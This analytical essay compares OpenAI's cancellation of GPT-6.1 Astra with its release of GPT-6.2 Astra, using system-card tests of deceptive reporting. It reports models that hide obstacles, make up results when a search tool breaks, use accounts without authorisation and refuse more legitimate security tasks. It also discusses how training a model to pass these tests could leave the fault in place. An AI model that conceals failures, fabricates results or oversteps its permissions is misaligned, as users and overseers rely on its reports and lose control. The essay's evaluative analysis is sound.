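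The comparison with car brakes works well for a model that uses accounts without permission. It works less well as a general standard because every model fails sometimes, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. Carmakers and regulators also accept that a very small share of brakes will fail, and they have to decide what share is acceptable. A similar decision about GPT-6.1 Astra would require knowing how likely it was to cause harm, and Baronchelli acknowledged that the information released so far didn't show this.

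Baronchelli also warned that tests of a single agent can miss a danger, because the behaviour of a group of agents can change with its size. A model that rarely ignores boundaries when tested alone could do so more often as it interacts with other agents in a team, which is how many companies now use such models.

Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests, but he wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that if OpenAI trained the model until it passed the two tests, the underlying fault wouldn't necessarily be gone, so he wanted evidence that any improvement held up in other situations. This seems right, especially for honesty, because a model could learn to report a missing file in the kind of task that OpenAI tests and still not report a failed calculation elsewhere.

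Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the decision only a small step and asked for government-led regulation with enforceable boundaries. OpenAI's next decision about an Astra model gave his view more support, because the company was free to reach a different result on a similar fault.

### What the tests found in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. The system card for the two models reports tests of whether they deceive users about their own work. One test, Blocker Deception, measures how often a model that runs into an obstacle, such as a missing file, leaves it out when reporting to the user. For example, if a user asks for the year's total sales and the March file is missing, an honest report gives the total for the other eleven months and says that March is missing, while a deceptive report estimates March's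 sales or ignores them and presents the total as complete.

The technology site The New Stack reported that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, pointed out that a doubled rate means little without the starting rate, because a rare event is still rare when its rate doubles. 极客公园 gives the missing figures from the card.

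| Test | Before | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid a known obstacle | 11.09% | 22.28% | 24.08% |
| Made up results when the search tool was broken | 7.58% | 23.00% | Not given |

The earlier figures are presumably for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI uses for comparison in the card's summary. The New Stack's headline fits the obstacle test, where the rate almost exactly doubled, but in the search test the rate of invention roughly tripled. The larger increase deserved at least as much attention, because someone who asks an agent to look something up will assume that it did.

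The rise in hidden obstacles is probably not due to chance. Even if OpenAI had run only 100 tasks per model, two equally honest models would show a gap this wide only about 3% of the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of more than a fifth applies only to tasks in which something goes wrong, not to all its reports. If a company runs 10,000 tasks a week and 5% of them hit an obstacle, it would receive about 111 misleading reports a week instead of 55, or 1.11% of all tasks instead of 0.55%.

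A more capable model might also run into fewer obstacles. If GPT-6.2 Astra got stuck half as often as its predecessor, users would see about as many misleading reports as before. Better skills could reduce how many tests a model fails to fix, but they won't restore a missing file. A developer could find out by counting hidden obstacles across a realistic sample of work, including the tasks where nothing went wrong.

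Omissions also differ in how much they matter. Little harm is done if the agent finds the missing March file in a backup and uses it without saying so, but if it invents the figures without saying so, somebody could make a bad decision based on them. A rate of 22.28% could consist mostly of either kind, so we can't tell how serious the regression is without a breakdown by severity.

The test probably misses some reports that mention an obstacle but explain it badly. A user who can't understand a report may be no better informed than if it had left the obstacle out. According to Owen, the developer Theo Browne sent OpenAI a letter of feedback before the release. Browne had asked the model to build a level for a game, and after two hours it stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files another process would write to, which no user could have answered. 极客公园 reports that Browne also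 asked the model to explain things in the simplest possible terms, but this had no effect.

Browne's complaint was the kind of qualitative warning that OpenAI had promised to take more seriously after the GPT-4o update, though it reflects one developer's experience, and he praised the model's code reviews. It also shows why it is hard to decide how persistent a model should be. GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead without checking back, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra stopped a long job over a question it should have settled itself.

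### OpenAI's case for releasing it

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better results on demanding tasks, fewer output tokens and lower costs. OpenAI cut Astra's price by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. These are good reasons to want the model, but they don't explain why its less honest reporting was acceptable.

According to the card's summary, which Mowshowitz relays, both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that resemble real work by agents. If so, OpenAI could have justified its decision by treating the hidden obstacles as one bad result among many acceptable ones. It could also have reasoned that developers can run the code themselves and that publishing the result would warn them.

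Mowshowitz isn't reassured by the similar scores. He already considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", and he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score to mean that OpenAI is losing ground. His argument is plausible but hard to check, because it would apply to almost any score a capable model could get. The reporting results are more useful, since the model did worse even on tests that it might have recognised.

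The argument that users can check is weaker for long tasks. Owen points out that cheaper tokens make long sessions more affordable, and that people supervise least and rely most on the final summary in those sessions. Owen recommends running the tests yourself and looking first at any changes the agent made to them. This is sensible, but it uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Whether the price cut makes up for this depends on the cost of a hidden failure. Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding tasks a week and saves $1 on each. If 5% of the tasks hit an obstacle, GPT-6.2 Astra hides about 5.6 more obstacles a week than its predecessor did. The company saves money overall only if each extra hidden obstacle costs it less than about $180, or perhaps two hours of a programmer's time. A bug that reaches customers could easily cost more.

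Better work would change this calculation, but the evidence that the model codes better is mixed. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, it scored 53, the same as its predecessor. The people most exposed to hidden coding failures were therefore getting a cheaper model but not a clearly better one.

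OpenAI did limit the release of GPT-6.2, launching it in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API but not in the ordinary ChatGPT conversations that hundreds of millions of people use. This reduced the effect of some other regressions, such as a fall from 58.7% to 53.3% on a mental-health benchmark, which 极客公园 attributes to the model answering too quickly, before asking about the user's circumstances. The limit did little about false reporting, because people use Work and Codex to give the model long tasks and rely on its account of them.

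### Whether one standard explains both Astra decisions

OpenAI compared both models with a predecessor, and both did worse at reporting their own work. It blocked one and released the other.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within what users authorised | Worse than its predecessor | Not singled out as worse; similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Reporting its own work | Worse, by an undisclosed amount | Hid obstacles about twice as often |
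| Main expected benefit | Better work without human help | Better results at a lower price |
| Decision | Cancelled in September 2026 | Released in November 2026 |

A strict no-regression rule can't explain both decisions, since it would have blocked GPT-6.2 Astra as well. It would also have blocked the updated GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI gave to free users less than two weeks after the cancellation even though it handled hard cases of teenagers' emotional reliance much worse than GPT-5.6 Luna had.

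OpenAI may have decided that overreach should block a launch, while false reporting calls for a warning to users. An agent that uses an account without permission can delete files or send messages that nobody can take back, whereas a misleading report does harm only if someone relies on it. This standard would explain both decisions, and it is a reasonable way to rank the two faults. But it would also allow a launch when deception is the only fault, even if the rate doubles, which is hard to reconcile with the stricter reading of OpenAI's promise.

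How often the two faults occurred together could also have been decisive. Suppose GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authority in 2% of tasks and hid 11% of those cases. Hidden overreach would then occur in 0.22% of tasks. The share would rise to 0.88% in a model that doubled both rates and to 0.44% in one that doubled only the rate of concealment. OpenAI could reasonably block a fourfold rise and accept a twofold one, but it would still need to explain where it set the limit and why.

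Alternatively, OpenAI may have applied the same limit to false reporting both times, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse. Its score on a test like Blocker Deception would help decide between these explanations. If it hid obstacles in 60% of cases, a limit between 22.28% and 60% would account for both decisions. If it hid them in 15%, it was more honest than the model OpenAI released, so false reporting can't have been the main reason for the cancellation. If the score was about 22%, the decisions must have differed because of overreach, the expected benefits or something other than safety.

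OpenAI's commercial position had changed between the decisions. In late September, GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so withholding its successor did the company relatively little commercial harm. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same prices that OpenAI then set for GPT-6.2 Astra. 极客公园 describes the release as a hurried compromise by a company that had moved many of its engineers to safety work. The timing fits this account but doesn't prove it, since a company would also want to release a model once it had fixed the worst faults. A standard that loosened whenever a competitor launched a model would offer users little protection.

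OpenAI repaired other faults in GPT-6.2 Astra before release. After SecureBio reported on October 30 that an early version rarely refused to help with evading biological screening, OpenAI supplied updated versions within a week. 极客公园 reports that OpenAI also made the model refuse more cybersecurity requests, and that the share of legitimate security tasks it would help with fell from 90.7% to 78.1%. So OpenAI made the model noticeably less useful to reduce misuse, but released it with its reporting fault still present.

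There may be a technical reason for the difference. A request for help with evading biological screening is fairly easy to recognise, so a developer can train the model to refuse it. False reporting can happen in any task, and a fix in one kind of work may not carry over to another. But the pattern also resembles the GPT-4o update, when harm by malicious users could block a launch but harm to ordinary users usually couldn't. OpenAI measured and disclosed the ordinary harm this time, which is an improvement on April 2025, but the effect on the release was much the same.

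### What OpenAI would have to publish

OpenAI could make the decisions comparable by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests it used for GPT-6.2 Astra. This would do it little commercial harm, since the model was cancelled. Both models' results would have to come from the same version of each test. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra, dated September 3, lists "Coding Deception" among its tests, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published October 7, lists "Blocker Deception" instead. If OpenAI changed more than the name, GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a different test from the one GPT-6.2 Astra did badly on.

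The company would also need to report each model's score on staying within its authority and how many of the failures were serious. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra's results were similar on "most" alignment evaluations could be true even if the model did badly on the one that had counted most against GPT-6.1 Astra.

Numbers alone wouldn't show whether OpenAI had applied a standard or chosen one afterwards. Outsiders would need to see the limit the company set before it had the results or, if it set none, its reasons for the decision. If someone granted an exception for GPT-6.2 Astra, the record should show who did so and what they expected users to gain. It should also show whether staff tried to fix the false reporting, how long a further attempt would have taken, and why they didn't wait.

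The published figures would also have to remain traceable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's results after posting them on September 3. Correcting errors is better than leaving them, but a reader who sees only the latest version can't tell whether a model met a limit on the day of its release. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a change log, which is the right remedy if it records the old figures as well as the new ones.

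Outside testers could check some of this without OpenAI publishing everything. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks over less than three weeks and delivered its final report four days before the launch. A similar group could give each new model tasks with planted obstacles, keep the tasks secret so nobody could train on them, and publish how often the model hid the obstacles. This would also address much of Barez's concern, because a model that had learned to pass only OpenAI's own tests would probably do worse on someone else's.

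Developers have a legal reason to say as little as possible about models they withhold. In *Garcia*, the judge treated Google's alleged refusal to release an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, as evidence that Google had known about the dangers of Character.AI's app. If a hidden failure in GPT-6.2 Astra injured somebody, plaintiffs could use a detailed account of why GPT-6.1 Astra failed against OpenAI in the same way.
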